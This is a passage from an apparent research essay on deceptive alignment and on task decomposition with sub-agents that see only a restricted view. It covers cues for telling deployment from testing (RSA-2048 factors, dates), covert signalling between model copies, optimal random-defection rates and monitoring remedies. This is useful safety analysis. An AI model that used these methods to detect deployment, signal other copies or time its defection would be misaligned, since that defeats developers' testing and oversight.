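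Pointers let sub-agents get context only when they need it. For example, Christiano imagined describing a user as mostly caring about [y] in situations of type [x], unless the action could affect any of [z]. Each bracketed term is a pointer that could lead to a large tree of further detail, which a sub-agent opens only if it seems relevant. This keeps the starting query short and familiar. But a sub-agent that reads only the top line still has to guess which pointer leads to the exception, much as the earlier sub-agent had to think to ask about backups.

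A sub-agent can also state what its answer depends on. If it replies "yes, if there is a current backup", it doesn't have to know whether a backup exists. The sub-agent above it has to find out, and that sub-agent's query gets longer with each condition it receives. After a few levels, the root could face a long list of conditions in a combination that never came up in testing.

None of this would catch a harmful plan whose steps are each reasonable on their own, because someone has to look at many of the steps together to notice it. Even for the lease, a ten-word record of what each of the 129 sub-agents was asked would run to 1,290 words. That is more than 3,300 bits by Saunders's conversion, so the only reader able to notice a harmful pattern would also be the easiest to attack.

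## Models that can tell deployment from training

The bound on failures assumes that a model behaves the same way whenever it sees the same query. A model can satisfy that assumption and pass every test, yet still be dangerous if it behaves badly on a query that comes up only in deployment. For most models, a slight difference between test queries and deployment queries causes a few extra mistakes. But a model that behaves well only while it might be corrected could use that difference to work out that testing is over.

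### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers models that have learned to search for actions that score well on some goal. Training selects for good results on the developers' goal, but the model's own goal may be a different one that happened to produce the same actions. In deceptive alignment, the model has learned what training rewards and pursues it only to avoid being modified. Once it expects no further modification, it pursues its own goal instead, a switch the paper calls defection.

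Their example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B during training, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it pretends to share the training goal by going to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three, which serves its own goal better.

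The paper gives three conditions for this. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, the model must have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might limit the model's access to information about its training, but they doubt how far this is possible. Training itself can build in such information, because a model performs better when it can predict what will score well.

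Restricting what X sees limits only what arrives in the query. X's parameters still hold whatever it learned in training, so the restriction can't stop it from becoming deceptive. It might slow the process down a little, because sub-agents start afresh each time, and Hubinger and colleagues think a model could work out the training goal faster if it had a memory that carried over between tasks.

The paper's section on distribution shift explains why near-identical distributions may not be enough. A small shift usually does little harm if it doesn't affect the parts of the input that matter for the task. But a sufficiently advanced deceptive model would look for exactly the differences that don't matter for the task, because any of them could show that training had ended. The authors doubt that developers could remove every detectable difference, partly because a system that never encounters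 anything new can't solve new problems.

Splitting tasks into small queries partly answers that objection, because a lease can be new to the system even if every query the splitters receive is old. Their other reason is harder to answer. Some differences between training and use are so subtle that testers may be unable to reproduce them.

### A cue that testers can't forge

Paul Christiano's example of such a difference uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but anyone given them can check them with one multiplication. Suppose a model behaves badly if its input contains the two factors and behaves well otherwise. A commenter under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's point that even an adversary who understood this model perfectly couldn't find an input that triggers the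 bad behavior, because the adversary would have to factor the number first. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model may encounter them in deployment and behave badly.

The same commenter calls the example "somewhat contrived", but in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger generalises it to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Some conditions may be impossible to produce. Another commenter in the earlier discussion suggested a model that misbehaves when it sees text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so an adversary couldn't show that the trigger was possible.

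The RSA-2048 example still works as of early December 2026, although factoring has advanced quickly this year. Weis used Claude to factor an 896-bit number from the same family on September 19 and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis is an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors, and that RSA-2048 remains out of reach of ordinary computers. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering of a known method, with no mathematical breakthrough. On December 1, it listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring the record number.

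In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had secretly broken 2,048-bit RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the rumours didn't concern RSA.

RSA-896 is an example of how such a cue can arise. Developers who finished testing a model in August 2026 couldn't have included RSA-896's factors in their tests without factoring the number themselves. If the model was still in use in October, a user could have pasted the factors into a query. Developers who test a model now can easily include them, so the factors no longer distinguish testing from use.

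Most cues are far more ordinary. Hubinger points out that if a model trains on text from the web, the date is likely to be a good guide to whether it is still in training. Testers can't include the factors of RSA-2048 in a test, but they can forge dates, for example by writing 2031 on a lease and checking whether the model behaves differently. A date is therefore a problem mainly when testers forget to vary it.

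### What a restricted view hides

Hubinger and colleagues list several differences that a deceptive model might detect. A restricted view hides some of them much better than others:

| Difference between training and use | What a sub-agent with a restricted view could detect |
|---|---|
| Training takes place in a simulation | Only what shows in the few words it reads |
| The system runs for longer in use | Nothing if it starts afresh, unless its budget or the position numbers are larger than in training |
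| The model has more memories in use | Nothing, because it keeps none |
| Attackers are present | Only an attack short enough to fit |
| RSA-2048 has been factored | A claim that it has, but not the factors |
| There is a good opportunity to defect | Very little, because it rarely knows what its reply is for |

The strict form of the restriction is especially useful against unforgeable cues, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Each factor is about 1,024 bits long, but a sub-agent limited to a set of 10⁸ permitted queries can receive only about 27 bits. Another sub-agent could tell it that someone had factored the number, but testers could write that message too. A few digits of a factor would not help, because the model does not know the factors in advance and could not check them.

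If the developers can list every permitted query, they can produce any of them. According to *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, developers could eliminate deceptive behaviour in models generally if they could test every possible input, but the set of inputs is so large that this is completely infeasible. Low-bandwidth oversight could make the set small enough to test. If the developers tested every permitted query on a model that always gives the same reply to the same query, they wouldn't need to know whether it was deceptive.

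This advantage disappears quickly as the view grows. Both factors fit into Sandlund's 8,000-token window, with plenty of room left for dates, names and recent events. His sub-agents can also see the document's length, and a deceptive model could treat an unusually large length as a sign that the task was real.

A short message can also contain a clue that the system is deployed. One of the 64 clauses in the lease might say, "The tenancy begins on 1 March 2031", and some checker has to read it. The system could put the date behind a pointer, but a sub-agent can open pointers or ask another sub-agent what year it is. Either action would leave a record, whereas a model that reads the whole document can notice the date without doing anything visible. Testers could spot a sub-agent that wastes its budget by repeatedly opening dates to answer questions about pets.

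Sub-agents could also pass a cue on. Suppose the checker that reads the 2031 clause replies with a pointer to it, although the clause has nothing to do with animals. The splitters above it would then see an unexpected pointer. Because the sub-agents are all copies of X, they could in principle treat this as a signal without having communicated about it. A fixed menu of replies doesn't rule this out, since choosing between "none" and a pointer is enough to send one bit. But with a fixed menu, testers can produce the same signal and see how the other sub-agents react.

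### How little a rare cue changes the distribution

A deceptive model needs only one reliable cue, which can be so rare that measures of similarity barely register it.

Suppose deployment queries are exactly like test queries except that one in a million contains a cue that never appears in testing. The density ratio for those queries is infinite, but the smoothed measure excludes them with an ε of only 10⁻⁶. C is then 1, and the two distributions appear to match almost perfectly.

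| Share of deployment queries with the cue | Smallest ε that covers it | Best possible accuracy in telling the distributions apart | Random deployment queries needed for a 95% chance of including one | Chance that a 10,000-call task includes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 50.005% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 50.00005% | 3 million | 1% |

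The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of test and deployment queries. A classifier that is right 50.00005% of the time is useless as a warning. The sample sizes are only large enough to include a cued query, and someone would still have to notice that the cue mattered.

The bound on failures still holds, because it already counts every ignored query as a failure. This is very pessimistic for an ordinary model. If one deployment query in a million mentions a parrot, the model will probably handle most of those queries well. A deceptive model could fail on every one, so for that model the worst case in the formula becomes the expected case.

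The bound also counts all failures equally, however much damage they do. A system that handles 1,000 tasks a day, each with 10,000 calls, would receive about ten cued queries daily. If they arrived at random, most would probably go to sub-agents that could do little except return the wrong clause. But a model may choose when to defect, and Hubinger warns that some inputs may matter more to a deceptive model than others and that these could be the ones where defection does the most damage. The harm could therefore be worse than an average-case guarantee suggests, even if the training and deployment distributions were identical.

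### Whether developers can hide the stage from a useful model

In an online exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, Hubinger said he expected it to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to keep a model that operates in the real world from working out whether it is in training. Almost any access to internet text would reveal the year, whether anyone had factored RSA-2048 and whether other models were defecting.

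Kosoy had proposed training a model entirely on synthetic environments, drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple ones. The model would learn to make predictions safely in unfamiliar environments and to ask for help when it wasn't confident. If the real world counts as one more draw from the same distribution, the model has no way to tell deployment from training.

Hubinger objected that nobody builds systems this way and that the results wouldn't be competitive. Successful neural networks exploit patterns that are common in our world, and he expected later training on real data to outweigh any benefit from training on synthetic data. Kosoy replied that the absence of such systems was only weak evidence against the approach, and that synthetic training might even improve capabilities by teaching a model to learn from less data.

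Kosoy and Hubinger eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in Kosoy's assumption that the real world is a plausible draw from the training distribution. Hubinger seriously questioned whether this assumption could be of practical use. If it fails, the model can tell that something has changed.

Restricting what a model sees is a different way to hide whether it is in training or deployment. Kosoy's model would know nothing in particular about the real world, whereas X can know a great deal about it but sees very little of the current situation. This seems promising for the splitters, which need only a standard question and two short replies. It is much less promising for a root sub-agent that has to understand what a particular user wants, because the details that make a request clear often also make it recognisably real. Hubinger's doubt was about models that operate in the world, and the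 sub-agents as a group have to do that even if most of them individually don't.

Christiano was more optimistic about studying the problem in advance. He put the chance at more than 50% that, if deceptive alignment emerges, researchers can study it under controlled conditions and measure whether their remedies work. For restricted views, one useful experiment would be to train copies of X to classify queries as coming from testing or use, while varying how many tokens each copy could read. A copy of X would do this better than a simple classifier because it could use all of X's knowledge of dates, events and the way developers write tests. The researchers would also need to plant rare cues, since average accuracy could stay near 50% even if the model recognised every one.

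### Defecting at random

A model that can't tell the stages apart may still defect at random, as in Kokotajlo's objection to *Learning the prior*. In the grid example, suppose the robot doesn't know which of the five runs it is in, so it goes to B with the same probability p each time until the developers modify it. It reaches B once if it is caught in training. If it goes to A in both training runs, it can expect to reach B 3p times afterwards. The expected total is

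1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²

Hubinger and colleagues give the best value of p as about 0.61, but this formula gives the highest expected total, 1.13, when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. With either value, gambling does slightly better than always going to B, which gives 1, and much better than always going to A, which gives 0.

The example makes gambling look attractive because there are only two training runs. With many tests, a random defector has to defect very rarely or it will be caught. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a model that gains only if it defects at least once during deployment. Let m be the number of tests, n the number of calls in use and q the chance that the model cooperates on each call. The chance that it passes every test and then defects is

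qᵐ(1 − qⁿ)

which is highest when qⁿ = m/(m + n). A model that follows this strategy and passes the tests therefore has a chance of n/(m + n) of defecting in use.

With 100 million tests, that chance is about 0.01% for a single task of 10,000 calls, 9% for 1,000 tasks and 50% for 10,000 tasks. Identical distributions do not reduce these figures. But a model planning for 1,000 tasks would have about a 61% chance of being caught in testing. If it instead waited for a cue that never appeared in the tests, it would have no chance of being caught in testing.

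Hubinger found that a disaster is much less likely if it takes more than one defection to cause it. Suppose a model has passed 100 million independent tests, every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, and the next 1,000 tasks require 10 million calls to it. The chance of at least one failure is about 9%, but the chance of three or more is below 0.1%.

Voting can also stop random defection if the copies defect independently, but it can't stop defection triggered by a cue, which, like an attack, works on every copy. Hiding the cues is therefore valuable even though random defection remains possible, because a deceptive model then has to risk being caught in testing or outvoted when it defects.

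### Remedies that don't depend on hiding the stage

Developers can also try to make the threat of correction permanent. Random checks during deployment can work even if the model knows it is deployed, provided it can't predict which answers people will check. Continued training works similarly, since developers can still modify the model if it defects after release. However, *whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated* points out that developers can train only on past interactions, which may differ subtly from current ones, and a model could use that difference to tell them apart.

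Another approach is to look for the trigger inside the model. Christiano proposed having an adversary describe a dangerous input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it. An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. Hubinger's version weights each description by how likely such an input is to come up in use. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it needs to understand how the model works. A commenter under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggested editing the model so that it acts as if the trigger were present. Another replied that the model could hide the trigger so thoroughly that finding it would be impractical.

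Restricting X's view does little to make this inspection easier. X is the same network whether it reads ten words or 8,000 tokens, and its parameters could contain a trigger for inputs that the restriction blocks. That trigger would be harmless while the restriction held, but it could become dangerous if the developers later widened the view to make the system more capable.
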